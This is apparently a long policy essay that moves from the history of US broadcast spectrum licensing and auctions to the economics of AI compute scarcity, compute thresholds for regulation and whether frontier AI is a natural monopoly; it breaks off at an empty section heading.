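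Licensing gave politicians influence over broadcasters. The First Amendment prevents the government from ordering a station to change its programmes, but a station whose licence is up for renewal has reason to act on the government's hints. People at the FCC called this "regulation by raised eyebrow". Hazlett and colleagues describe how Lyndon Johnson, as a congressman, befriended the agency's chairman and staff and built a family fortune in radio and television stations. In 1970 Charles Colson, an aide to President Nixon, visited the heads of the three networks to press for friendlier coverage and reported that they were "very much afraid of us".

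Hazlett argues that politicians valued this influence more than auction revenue, which would have gone to the Treasury rather than to them. The 1993 law that authorised auctions fits this explanation well. It covered telephone, paging and other subscription services but excluded over-the-air radio and television, the only services where influence over content was worth much. The explanation fits mobile phones less well. Congress let the FCC give away cellular licences by lottery in the 1980s, although nobody wanted to supervise telephone conversations. Hazlett answers that officials who manage public property do not personally lose when they give it away, but habit and lobbying by likely recipients may explain the lotteries just as well.

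The lotteries were a fiasco. Applicants had to show that they could run a telephone company, so consultants sold them the engineering plans and financial documents. The FCC received nearly 400,000 applications for about 1,400 licences, and a warehouse that held them collapsed. Hazlett estimates that between $500 million and $1 billion was wasted on applications. By 1993 the waste was obvious, mobile phones had become more important to the economy than broadcasting, and Congress needed revenue for its budget.

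### What the auctions showed

New Zealand began to auction licences in 1989. The first American auction opened on 25 July 1994 with ten national paging licences. It closed after four days and 47 rounds, with winning bids totalling $617 million. Hazlett and colleagues count 73 FCC auctions through 2008, which sold 27,484 licences and collected $52.6 billion. Dozens of countries now use auctions.

In the usual auction design, companies bid on many licences at once, in timed rounds. They see each other's offers, and the prices of contested licences rise until a round brings no new bids. A telephone company needs licences that fit together into a network, and this format lets it switch to a different combination as prices change. In one auction that ended in March 1995, Sprint won 29 of the 51 regional licences it needed for national coverage, and it began service later that year. Companies that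 had started with lottery licences took years to assemble national networks by buying licences one at a time.

Hazlett and colleagues estimated that the auctions had saved the United States about $17 billion. They used a rule of thumb that taxes discourage useful activity, at a cost of roughly 33 cents for each dollar raised, so the government avoids that cost when a dollar from an auction replaces a dollar of tax. The estimate leaves out any benefit from getting licences to the right companies. They also reported that mobile phone companies' revenue per minute fell from over 50 cents before the 1995 auction to 6.4 cents in 2007. Auctions deserve only part of the credit, because the new licences brought competitors into local markets that had previously had two suppliers. More licences might have lowered prices even if the FCC had given them away.

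Some auctions went badly. Companies used the last digits of their bids to signal to each other, so a company might end a bid in 326 to show interest in licence number 326. The FCC ended this by no longer letting bidders choose their own amounts. In 1996 the FCC reserved a set of licences for small businesses and offered them cheap credit. The small businesses bid more than twice what unsubsidised companies had paid for similar licences, and several went bankrupt.

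The record shows that governments can sell licences, but it is a much weaker test of Coase's larger proposal that owners should decide how to use their frequencies. Mobile phone companies now have nearly that much freedom, but officials still decide how much spectrum goes to mobile phones and how much to television. A government that sells licences also has a motive to limit their number, because scarce licences sell for more.

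### Wi-Fi and the spectrum commons

Other critics think Coase's property rights are themselves out of date. Wi-Fi routers and cordless phones share frequencies that nobody owns and that people can use without a licence. The legal scholar Yochai Benkler argued in 2002 that nobody would need to own or control the spectrum if people bought smart radios that followed common rules to avoid interfering with each other.

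Hazlett and colleagues reply that these bands are still regulated, because the FCC must approve every device and limits its power. They add that telephone companies would use free bands if they could, yet bid $19 billion for exclusive licences in a single auction in 2008. This is good evidence that a commons cannot replace exclusive rights for nationwide networks. It has little bearing on signals that only have to cross a living room, where millions of households would have to negotiate with their neighbours and each would gain very little. Coase's own reasoning favours a common rule in that case. Hazlett and colleagues partly concede this in a footnote, where they suggest leaving very low-power signals to local landowners rather than to the owner of the frequency.

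So the commons argument corrects Coase on which rights suit which use. It doesn't support the older scarcity argument, since a household with a Wi-Fi router has no duty to present both sides of an issue.

### What became of the scarcity argument in law

The FCC abolished the fairness doctrine in 1987. Trouillard stresses that this was the agency's policy choice, since the Supreme Court never struck the doctrine down. The Court was visibly less comfortable with the scarcity argument by then, and it dealt with the subject in a footnote in a 1984 case about public broadcasters' editorials.

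In *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997), the Court refused to extend the scarcity argument to the internet, which it said could "hardly be considered a 'scarce' expressive commodity", but it still listed the early shortage of frequencies among the special reasons for regulating broadcasters. In March 2005, John Berresford of the FCC's Media Bureau called the scarcity rationale "An Idea Whose Time Has Passed" in the title of a staff paper, which did not bind the agency. Benjamin (2002), in *The Logic of Scarcity*, found it hard to name any economist or law professor who accepted scarcity as a reason to treat broadcasting differently from print.

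*Red Lion* still stands, even though its reasoning does not hold up. When Trouillard surveyed the case law in 2024, the Court had never held broadcast licensing or the fairness doctrine unconstitutional. She takes this as further evidence that the duties rested on the legal privilege of holding a licence rather than on scarcity. American law shields social media platforms from liability for most of what their users post, and she suggests that Congress could likewise make that protection conditional on public-service duties.

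Her account describes the decisions better than scarcity does, because it explains why the Court let the rules stand even where channels were vacant, and why they survived the arrival of cable and the internet. As a justification for regulation, it has two weaknesses. First, almost every business depends on some legal privilege, such as a land title, a patent or limited liability, so the argument needs a further principle to determine which privileges carry duties and how heavy those duties may be. Second, it shows at most that the state may attach conditions, not that any particular condition does some good.

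One version of the argument, which Benjamin attributes to the legal scholar Charles Logan, is that licence holders owe the duties in return for a free licence. But only the first holder got the licence free. Many current owners bought their stations from someone else at a price that included the licence's value, and they now bear the duties too. When the government auctions a licence, even the first holder pays for it.

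### The public-interest power in 2025 and 2026

Brendan Carr, whom President Trump made chairman of the FCC in January 2025, defends the agency's power over broadcasters in terms much like Trouillard's. He wrote in an FCC letter that broadcasters first got their spectrum from the government for free and that their public-interest obligations "flow from their spectrum licenses". According to Fox News's *FCC chair reacts to Kimmel, Colbert criticism of policy push*, he said late-night hosts who dislike the rules can move to cable, a podcast or a streaming service, but have to comply if they want the "privilege" of broadcasting on a public resource. His argument does not rely on scarcity, and the alternatives he lists are evidence that the public has plenty of other channels.

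Soon after taking over, Carr reopened three news distortion complaints that his predecessor had closed (The Desk, 2026). The FCC's news distortion policy prohibits broadcasters from deliberately slanting the news, and between 1969 and 2019 the agency found broadcasters liable in only eight cases. TV Insider's *How Trump's FCC Has Already Changed the Media (Possibly Forever)* describes how Carr invoked the policy against the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, over an interview with Kamala Harris, and against Jimmy Kimmel's comedy show on ABC. In January 2026 he announced that talk shows that interview candidates would have to follow the equal-time rule, and that the FCC would examine whether a show's slant favours one party.

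In March 2026 Trump complained about coverage of the American and Israeli strikes on Iran. Carr shared the complaint and wrote that broadcasters running "hoaxes and news distortions" could still "correct course before their license renewals come up" (Fortune, 2026). In April the FCC began an early review of ABC's licences. WSB-TV notes that the review began during a dispute over a Kimmel joke that had offended Trump, although the agency gave the company's diversity practices as its reason.

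Carr denies that the FCC threatened to revoke licences unless Disney, which owns ABC, fired Kimmel. In a 2026 letter Carr also pointed out that Congress wrote the equal-time rule and can repeal it. He is right about the rule, which is far older than his chairmanship. The public-interest standard is much vaguer. According to The Desk (2025), neither Congress nor the FCC has ever defined the term. A station facing renewal cannot tell what would satisfy the standard, so a threat can work even if the FCC never carries it out.

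The record under Johnson and Nixon makes it harder to believe that these events were one administration's abuse of a sound power. Trouillard's theory would not necessarily permit them, since she accepts such duties only where they serve the purposes of free speech. But nothing in the licensing system enforces that limit before a station has given in.

### Four findings for other industries

**Scarcity alone does not justify special regulation.** Where a price can ration the resource, a shortage is a reason to charge for it. Anyone who argues for regulation has to identify another problem, such as one company controlling the whole supply, and prove it with separate evidence.

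**Interference still justifies defining rights.** When one person's use of a resource spoils another's, someone has to define and enforce what each may do. Courts and bargaining may be enough for two radio stations, a shared technical rule suits millions of routers, and general regulation may suit a smoky city. The choice depends mainly on how many people are involved and how hard it is for them to bargain with each other.

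**Law can create scarcity.** Hazlett and colleagues count 10,290 local television channels in the United States, about 17% of which were occupied by stations. Most of the rest were empty because the FCC used them as buffers against interference. In January 2000 the agency created a class of low-power radio stations to use idle frequencies, but in December Congress severely cut back the plan. Benjamin compares this to a government that licenses printing presses and then keeps some locked up. Before accepting a shortage as a reason for regulation, policymakers should therefore check how much of it existing rules have caused.

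**A licensing power can outlast the problem it was created to solve and be used for other purposes.** Congress created radio licensing in 1927 to end interference, and officials have since used it to protect incumbents and to put pressure on broadcasters over their news coverage. A precise standard for licensing decisions, an expiry date for the power itself and quick court review would each have limited this misuse. Proposals to license AI developers carry the same risk, particularly where an agency could refuse a licence on grounds as vague as the public interest.

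## Is computing power scarce in a way that justifies regulation?

AI developers want more compute than they can get. American regulators once drew wide powers from a shortage of radio frequencies, so it matters what kind of shortage this is. The word "scarcity" covers four different conditions:

- A fixed natural limit: nobody can produce more of the resource at any price. Radio frequencies come close, although better equipment gets more out of them.
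- Economic scarcity: people would use more than exists if it were free. This is true of nearly everything.
- A supply bottleneck: producers can make more, but demand has grown faster than they can build factories. Prices stay high until they catch up.
- Scarcity made by law: a rule keeps supply below what producers would otherwise deliver, as when the FCC left television channels empty.

### Where the shortages are

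An AI chip needs memory that can feed it data quickly enough. Manufacturers stack this high-bandwidth memory next to the processor and join the two through a process called advanced packaging. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that studies energy markets, follows these supply chains because they limit how much electricity data centres will use. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* describes a shortage of high-bandwidth memory that developed within six months and should last until at least the end of 2027. Its *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists memory and packaging among bottlenecks measured in years, along with gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines.

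These bottlenecks can be removed, and companies are spending heavily to do so. According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, the five largest American technology companies made $400 billion of capital investments in 2025 and are forecast to make $660 billion in 2026. The IEA thinks that new factories for chips and power equipment could push data centres' electricity use after 2030 above its current projections. Still, even a temporary shortage may matter to a company that cannot get memory until 2028, because two years is a long time in this industry.

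Electricity is nowhere near a natural limit. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the IEA's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 projects about 1,000 by 2030. This figure comes from the agency's Stated Policies Scenario, so it depends on what governments now say they will do (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). An earlier IEA projection of 950 terawatt-hours would have been around 3% of the world's electricity.

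The difficulty is getting a lot of power to one place. The same *Outlook* counts 93 large AI sites with a planned capacity of around 50 gigawatts, and *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales 2026) concludes that the real bottleneck is power grids, not chips. That may be too strong while memory is so scarce. Research firms at an October industry forum were more cautious, saying that the constraints now extend beyond chips to power, construction speed, immature technology and funding (Liu 2026, *AI infrastructure faces four hurdles*).

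Some American developers avoid the wait for a grid connection by burning natural gas on site. The IEA calculates that they have to build 30% to 70% more generating capacity than they need, because they have no grid to fall back on when a turbine stops. Turbines are also in short supply, after orders rose 70% in 2025, so generating power on site may not be faster. Companies consider it anyway, which suggests that the delay is expensive for them.

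### Shortages that governments create

Part of the wait for a grid connection is physical, since somebody has to build the lines and transformers. The rest comes from permits and the rules of the queue. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* counts more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects stalled in connection queues worldwide, and estimates that better grid technology and more flexible rules could let up to 1,600 gigawatts of them connect in the near term. The figures include wind farms, solar farms and batteries as well as data centres, so they do not measure how much compute the rules are holding back. But they suggest that different rules would relieve much of the shortage of connections.

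A queue also inflates demand. If a place in it costs little, a developer has reason to apply early, in several locations, and for more power than it needs. The IEA observes that data centres often oversize their grid connections at first and that not all planned projects will go ahead. The FCC's cellular lotteries also inflated demand. The usual remedies are deposits, proof that a project is ready to build, and charges that reflect the cost of the connection. The IEA also recommends non-firm connections, which give data centres power sooner if they agree to cut their use when the grid is under strain.

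Export controls create a deliberate shortage. In October 2022 the United States began to require licences for exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, and it has changed the rules several times since. A Chinese company that the rules exclude cannot get these chips by offering a higher price. China has restricted exports of minerals used in electronics, and the IEA lists trade restrictions on critical minerals and batteries among the pressures on data centre supply chains.

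The case for export controls depends on evidence about military power and national security. The case for building permits is mostly about preventing harm to outsiders, in this case the neighbours. Either case may be sound, but neither is an argument from scarcity. A government that has limited the supply of chips or sites cannot then use the shortage as an independent reason for deciding who gets the rest.

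### How compute differs from spectrum

| | Radio spectrum | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone make more? | No, only use it more efficiently | Yes, by building chip factories, data centres and power plants |
| Who owns it? | Under American law since 1927, nobody; users hold licences | Whoever buys the chips |
| How did the first user get it? | From the government, for decades free of charge | From a manufacturer, at a price |
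| Can the holder rent it out? | Within the terms of the licence | Yes, by the hour, to customers far away |
| Does one use spoil another? | Yes, on the same or nearby frequencies | No, if each customer has its own chips |
| What happens to unused time? | It is lost | It is lost, and the chips become obsolete as well |

Suppose two firms want the same cluster of 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. The month is worth $30 million to firm A and $20 million to firm B. The owner rents to A for slightly more than $20 million, or about $2.78 per chip-hour, of which $1 covers electricity and maintenance. B waits a month, finds another cluster or gives up. The firms could also take 5,000 chips each and run for roughly twice as long, whereas two radio stations in one city cannot both use the same frequency at once.

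The rental price also affects how many clusters companies build, whereas a high price for a radio licence cannot create new frequencies. At $2.78 an hour, a chip that runs all year earns its owner about $15,600 after running costs. If buying and housing the chip costs $40,000, the investment pays for itself in about two and a half years, which gives other companies a reason to build. As they do, the rental price falls. At $1.50 an hour, the same investment would take nine years to pay back, which is probably longer than the chip would stay competitive, so companies stop building.

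The scarcity argument for regulation is weaker for compute than it was for radio, because compute has no physical limit on its total supply and its users do not interfere with one another. As Coase argued about broadcasting, even limited spectrum and interference did not establish that officials should choose the users or supervise what they do.

### Does anything in AI resemble interference?

Customers who share a server can slow each other down. But one company owns the server, hears the complaints and loses the customers if it does nothing, so it has good reason to keep their workloads from interfering with each other.

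The electricity grid is a harder case, because thousands of users share it and no data centre owner bears all the harm from disturbing it. Supply and demand on a grid have to match from moment to moment. The IEA reports that server load in AI data centres repeatedly swings by more than 50% of rated capacity within a second. The chips in a training run work in step, so they can all start and stop together. If a 500-megawatt site swung by half, its demand would change by 250 megawatts. The OECD equates one megawatt with the average use of about 800 American homes, so that swing would match the average use of about 200,000 homes. Unless something absorbs the swings, voltage and frequency can move outside safe limits for everybody nearby.

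This is interference in the full sense, since one user's activity degrades what others receive. Too many people are involved for them to bargain with each other, which on Coase's own reasoning favours a general rule. A grid operator can limit how fast any large site changes its demand and let the company choose between installing batteries and using software to smooth that demand. Batteries are already a common solution, and the IEA thinks data centres worldwide could have 20 to 25 gigawatts of them by 2030.

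The rule would apply equally to a steelworks with an electric furnace. It has nothing to do with what a model can do or who may train one, so it justifies regulating electrical connections and gives an AI regulator no authority over anything else.

Two data centres that both want the last 200 megawatts on a line are competing for a scarce resource, but neither disturbs the other's supply. The grid company can charge for the capacity and for building more. It is usually a local monopoly that the state already regulates, so officials will have a say in those charges whether or not AI itself warrants regulation.

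### The best case for a scarcity justification

The supply of chips cannot rise quickly to meet demand, and it is reasonable to worry about what happens in the meantime. Buyers with the most money get the chips, owners of existing clusters make windfall profits, and universities and small firms may go without for years. By the time supply catches up, the leading developers may be too far ahead to catch. People who make this argument usually have one of three concerns.

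The first is research that would benefit many people who do not pay for it. A university that wants to study how models fail, for example, may be unable to outbid a company that sells subscriptions. Arrow gave much the same reason for thinking that markets invest too little in invention, and it would apply even if chips were plentiful. The natural remedy is a subsidy, which several governments have chosen. In January 2024, the US National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing that agencies and companies contribute. The European Union's AI Factories offer start-ups and researchers time on public supercomputers.

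Public computing clusters and grants for renting compute add little to the total supply during a bottleneck. While memory is in short supply, chips bought for a public cluster are unavailable to other buyers, and the grants are partly absorbed by higher rental prices. A government may still prefer the new allocation, but its spending does more to increase the total supply once factories can raise production in response.

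Small firms have a different complaint, that they cannot afford enough computing power. The OECD counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024, so the shortage has not kept new developers out. Few of them, however, could pay for the largest training runs. A firm that cannot afford a cluster because others value it more has not experienced a market failure. People who object because they think opportunities in AI should be spread more widely are making an argument about fairness, and they should say who deserves help and why.

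Hoarding is the most serious concern. Large cloud companies rent compute to AI developers and also build or fund their own models. Suppose one of them would earn $20 million by using a cluster itself, and an independent developer offers $30 million for it. If the developer's new model would cut the profits from the cloud company's chatbot by $15 million, renting the cluster out would net only $15 million, so the company refuses the highest bidder. Economists call this foreclosure. The OECD lists it among the main risks in hardware and cloud computing. It reports that in 2023 three companies had 74% of the global cloud market, and Nvidia had 90% of the market for the graphics processors that most AI developers use.

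A shortage makes foreclosure easier because the developer cannot go elsewhere, but the harm comes from the owner's market power. If the same number of chips were divided among twenty independent cloud companies, one of them would accept the $30 million. Competition law is the obvious tool, perhaps with a duty to rent on equal terms, like the common-carrier duty that Congress considered for gas pipelines. Investigators would need evidence that a company had refused profitable offers or left chips idle, since prudent companies also buy chips ahead of demand in a shortage. The OECD says that further analysis is needed to tell whether concentration in these markets harms competition.

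Capping the rental price of chips would be a worse idea. Like price ceilings on natural gas, a cap would create a shortage, leave officials to ration chips, and give investors less reason to build more capacity.

### A reason to regulate and a place to regulate

Much of the interest in regulating compute comes from governments' worries about what AI models can do, and chips are a convenient place to check. Similarly, customs officers inspect goods at ports because ships have to stop there, not because ports make smuggled goods dangerous.

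The best-known statement of the idea, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) by Sastry, Heim and colleagues, gives four reasons why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Large clusters are detectable because they fill buildings and draw a lot of power. Chips are physical objects, so a supplier can withhold them, whereas anyone can copy a file. Governments can count chips and estimate their performance. And only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that manufacture them. Governments could use these properties to see who is training large models, direct compute towards projects they favour, or enforce rules by cutting off violators. The paper also warns that badly designed controls could invade privacy, damage the economy and concentrate power.

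This argument for using compute as a regulatory checkpoint depends on there being few chip suppliers, not on chips being scarce. Large clusters would still be visible from the outside if chips became cheap and plentiful. But competition authorities worry about having so few suppliers, and a policy that brought in many more chipmakers would make compute a less convenient checkpoint.

Compute rules need a separate justification, most plausibly harm to outsiders or the risk of catastrophe, because a checkpoint is useful only if there is something worth checking for. They also risk giving an agency leverage over matters that Congress never put under its authority. The FCC used its power to license broadcasters to control network contracts, and an agency that could cut off a company's compute would have similar leverage.

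### How compute thresholds work

The commonest compute rule is a threshold: a developer has extra duties if it trains a model with more than a certain number of arithmetic operations. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in 2025, used 10^26, and some later American laws use the same number. A standard approximation for the operations in a training run is

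C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word) and D is the number of tokens it trains on. A model with one trillion such parameters and 17 trillion tokens needs about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the line. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a cluster of 30,000 chips takes about 98 days. The 10,000-chip cluster that firms A and B wanted would get through only a tenth of the threshold in its 30 days.

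Developers like the certainty of a rule based on the number of operations used in training. They can work out before training whether it applies to them, and anyone without tens of thousands of chips can ignore it. But the number of operations is only a proxy for what the model can do, which is what lawmakers care about, and the relation between the two keeps changing.

Training is becoming more efficient. Ball (2025), a policy researcher who favours certification by private bodies, estimated in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that algorithms improve by around 400% a year. Taken literally, that means the same result would take a fifth of the operations a year later. A model that needs 10^26 operations today would need 2 × 10^25 next year and 4 × 10^24 the year after, which the 10,000-chip cluster could finish in under two weeks. A computing threshold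 set to cover that model's abilities would therefore miss later models that reach the same abilities with fewer operations.

Compute is also getting cheaper, so more companies can afford 10^26 operations. Ball expects a fixed threshold to extend beyond the leading developers to smaller firms that may not be able to comply. The law can then cover harmless models from small companies even as models below the threshold gain dangerous abilities. Lawmakers can't correct both errors by raising or lowering the threshold.

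As computation shifts towards inference, training thresholds miss more of it. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and their developers train them to do so with an additional round of reinforcement learning. Ball points out that many thresholds set before this method was introduced would not have covered the first reasoning models, although these were plainly at the frontier. Running a model takes roughly 2 × N operations per token. For the trillion-parameter model, a 500-token reply takes 10^15 operations, and a 100,000-token chain of reasoning takes 200 times as many. The IEA similarly finds that video generation, reasoning and agentic tasks use hundreds or thousands of times as much electricity as a simple text query. Two models on the same side of a training threshold can therefore differ greatly in what they can do, depending on how long their users let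 them run.

These weaknesses matter a great deal if the law treats every model below the threshold as safe, but less if crossing the threshold leads only to closer scrutiny, such as a duty to test the model and report the results.

Ball would regulate the company instead of the model. That would cover models a developer uses only internally, as well as its security and research practices, and it would not go out of date whenever training methods change. But the law would still have to define which companies it covers. A threshold based on annual spending on AI research might work better than one based on the number of operations used in training, because a company could not get under it by moving effort from training to inference. Neither threshold would cover someone who downloads an open-weight model and removes its safeguards, which Ball notes often takes very little compute.

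## Is frontier AI a natural monopoly?

Even without the chip shortage, training a leading model would be very expensive and answering one more question with it would be cheap. Railways and gas pipelines also have high fixed costs and low running costs, and governments have regulated both as natural monopolies. Some economists and lawyers think AI developers belong in the same category.

### When one firm is cheaper than two

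Economists call the cost condition that defines a natural monopoly subadditivity. If C(q) is the cost of producing quantity q, costs are subadditive at Q when

C(Q) < C(q₁) + C(q₂) + … + C(qₙ)

for every way of dividing Q among two or more firms. Only costs count. A market with five firms in it can be a natural monopoly, and a market with one firm may not be.

Suppose an AI company pays F to train a model and then c for each query, so that C(q) = F + cq. If a second company trains an equally good model and takes some of the customers, the two companies together pay F twice. The waste is always F, however large the market is. With F at $1 billion and c at one cent, the yearly totals are:

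| Queries a year | Cost with one firm | Cost with two firms | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | $1.1 billion (11 cents each) | $2.1 billion (21 cents each) | 91% |
| 1 trillion | $11 billion (1.1 cents each) | $12 billion (1.2 cents each) | 9% |

Costs are subadditive in both rows, so both markets are natural monopolies by definition. But in the large market, a second firm raises costs by only 9%. Customers are better off if competition lowers prices by more than that, or if it produces better models.

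If two firms' models are interchangeable, each can win customers by charging slightly less than the other, until the price falls to one cent and both lose their $1 billion. Then one gives up and the survivor raises its price, so low prices today don't rule out a monopoly later. Both firms can last only if something stops the price war, for instance if customers prefer different models or neither firm has enough chips to serve everybody.

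### Models that go out of date

A leading AI model is out of date within a year or so, whereas a railway line lasts for decades. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months, while the cost of training the largest models doubles in about the same time. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites Epoch AI's work on both trends.

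The falling cost of training helps latecomers. A model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $354 million after a year and $125 million after two. A second firm that waits two years to copy it would waste only an eighth as much as one that copies it today. Goldstein and Salib, a philosopher and a law professor, compare this to a railway industry in which the cost of laying track halves every eight months. A few years after the first company built its line, a competitor could build another for very little.

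By then, however, many customers want a newer model. If both firms have to train a new leading model every year, they pay the fixed cost again each year, and at the frontier that cost grows by a factor of about 2.8 annually. The next table starts from one trillion queries and keeps the cost per query at one cent.

| Year | Cost of training a leading model | Extra cost of a second firm if demand doubles each year | Extra cost if demand quadruples each year |
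|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | 9% | 9% |
| 1 | $2.8 billion | 12% | 7% |
| 2 | $8 billion | 17% | 5% |
| 3 | $22.6 billion | 22% | 3% |

If demand grows faster than the cost of training leading models, the industry can support more firms each year.

### Network effects, oligopoly and political power

Three other conditions are often called monopoly. One is network effects, which a product has if it becomes more valuable to each user as others join. Among n users there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so a messaging service that grows from 10 users to 20 goes from 45 possible conversations to 190. One service can end up with all the users even if a second would cost almost nothing to build. Chatbot users gain little from each other directly, so the argument for network effects in AI is that more users produce more conversations, the company trains on them, and the better model attracts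 more users.

An oligopoly is a market in which a few firms supply most of the output. High fixed costs can cause it, but so can mergers, patents and customers' reluctance to switch. The small number of firms is therefore not enough to show that one firm could supply the whole market at a lower cost than several.

Political power is also distinct from natural monopoly. The only water company in a small town is a natural monopoly but has little influence outside the town, while a company with several strong competitors may still be able to put pressure on a government.

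### The argument that AI tends towards monopoly

The legal scholar Tejas Narechania made the cost argument in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022). In passages that Goldstein and Salib quote, he reasons that training is expensive and each query is cheap, so the average cost falls as use grows, and he concludes that "machine-learning-based applications seem computationally subadditive". He adds that the first application on the market collects data from real customers before any competitor can. But he concedes that software's fixed costs are small compared with those of a power plant and an electric grid, so competition between software companies wastes less.

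Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, extended the argument to the whole supply chain in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing AI*. According to a summary on *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, which Sitaraman directs, critical layers "are likely to be or already are monopolistic or oligopolistic". This is broader than a claim of natural monopoly, because it includes markets with several firms and does not depend on why there are so few. Their proposals include regulated prices, public alternatives to private AI services, and a share of the profits for users. They want governments to act early, because a fully consolidated monopolist would be better able to resist.

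Economists at first saw a similar danger. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) found that the most capable models had "a tendency towards natural monopoly". Brookings' summary of the paper, published under the same title, adds economies of scope, meaning that one company can make models for several uses more cheaply than separate companies can. At the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of its competitors. Korinek and Vipra revised the paper fourteen months later as *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024). By then, 16 developers had models that surpassed the original GPT-4, and the revised paper described competition as fierce.

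They still worry that frontier AI could become a natural monopoly. They argue that as training costs rise, a market of a given size supports fewer firms. But better models also make the market larger, and they found it unclear whether training costs or the market would grow faster. They also warn that digital platforms went through years of competition and heavy losses before one or two firms won each market.

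Their most distinctive argument is that an "intelligence feedback loop" may widen a leading company's lead. AI developers use their own models to write code and do research, so a company with a better internal model can build the next one faster. This would matter even if training were cheap, because competitors would still lack the best research tool. Whether the lead grows depends on how quickly further progress gets harder.

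Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk (2024) of the RAND Corporation took a more methodical approach in *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market*. They set out general criteria for a natural monopoly, described how companies produce foundation models (large general-purpose models that others can adapt), and then applied the criteria to the market at the time. This order is sensible because it keeps the test separate from the number of firms that happen to exist. Like the other early studies, their study predates the cheap Chinese models and most of the shift to reinforcement learning, which are central to the opposing case.

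### The argument against

Goldstein and Salib's simplest point is that the size of a fixed cost should be judged relative to demand. GPT-4 cost about $100 million to train, and they cite speculation that GPT-5 cost nearer $1 billion. They compare this with perhaps $5 billion for answering users' queries and $13 billion in expected revenue for OpenAI in 2025. By the first table's method, a second such company would add about 17% to the cost of serving the same customers.

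This shows that any natural monopoly is mild, not that there is none. Goldstein and Salib note that a factory with high fixed costs eventually reaches capacity, and then a second firm may be able to build the next factory more cheaply. But a trained model has no such limit, because its owner can copy the weights onto more chips for almost nothing and never has to train that model again. Their title is therefore too strong by their own definition, though their practical conclusion may still be right.

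Their $1 billion estimate is also too low. It covers one training run, and Korinek and Vipra point out that such estimates leave out the trial runs before it. A developer also has to pay researchers and buy data, and neither cost depends on the number of queries. Goldstein and Salib attribute the leading companies' large losses mainly to research and growth. But research is a fixed cost too, and a second company at the frontier would have to repeat much of it.

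But demand has grown enormously. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion in August 2026, more than 20 times the $3 billion that Korinek and Vipra give for the entire generative AI market in 2023. Korinek and Vipra also cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing behind Google's Gemini Ultra model in 2023. If that cost doubled every eight months, a leading training run would cost about $3 billion in 2026, or less than 5% of Anthropic's revenue. If research and failed experiments made the true fixed cost five times as large, it would still be less than a quarter of that revenue. This is a rough extrapolation, but it suggests that the market has so far kept up with training costs.

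Goldstein and Salib's second argument is that companies slightly behind the leaders can compete cheaply. They rely on the falling cost of matching a given model and on the scaling laws that relate compute to performance. In a 2020 estimate, a model's prediction error is proportional to compute raised to the power of about −0.05, so a developer that uses a tenth of the compute gets an error only about 12% higher. The weakness of this argument is that customers do not pay for low prediction error as such. A small difference in error may decide whether a model can finish a difficult programming job, and that may be the job customers pay for.

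Goldstein and Salib also doubt that user data gives the leading developers much protection from competitors. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem with a checkable answer and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. The supply of good problems and simulated environments matters most, and engineers can build these without any users. Korinek and Vipra likewise think that models don't improve mainly because of user data. User data could become more important as AI agents do more paid work, because their developers could learn which attempts succeeded in real offices, unless customers' contracts forbid it. Goldstein and Salib accept that something like this may happen, but consider the evidence weak.

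Goldstein and Salib also argue that some market power may be useful. A company that expects competitors to take all its profits immediately has little reason to invest in a better model, so innovation may be highest somewhere between monopoly and perfect competition. They credit this idea to Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt's Nobel-winning work on growth. The idea of a middle point comes mainly from a 2005 paper by Aghion, Howitt and three co-authors, who found it in data on British industries. That finding does not establish how many AI companies would be best, and Goldstein and Salib say only that the present number "might be near-optimal".

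### Prices, entry and exit

The OECD's price index for language models, which compares models of similar quality, fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. The OECD also found that the number of developers offering the best performance available at some price rose from two to eight in three years, and that a model usually keeps such a position for only a few months. But the cost of completing a task may have fallen less, or even risen, because AI agents use many more tokens per task than chatbots do.

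The price figures are weaker evidence against monopoly than they look, since a price war before weaker firms drop out would produce the same pattern. Korinek and Vipra reported in 2024 that the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of answering queries. Market shares are more informative. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Net Neutrality for AI* cites estimates by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that Anthropic receives 40% of what other companies pay to connect their software to AI models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. At the end of 2023, according to Korinek and Vipra, OpenAI's models brought in 69% of all spending on generative AI, partly through Microsoft, while Anthropic was too small to list separately. The two measures cover different things, but the change is too large for that to be the only explanation. The market looks like an oligopoly whose leader can lose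 its place.

Companies with enough money have been able to reach the frontier. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and 17 months later it had one of the three highest-ranked models. Smaller companies have found it harder to stay there. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's staff in return for a $650 million licensing deal, and Amazon and Google made similar arrangements with Adept and Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think rising investment requirements played an important part in these exits. If so, training costs limit the number of firms at the frontier, but the limit is well above one.

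### How close the followers are

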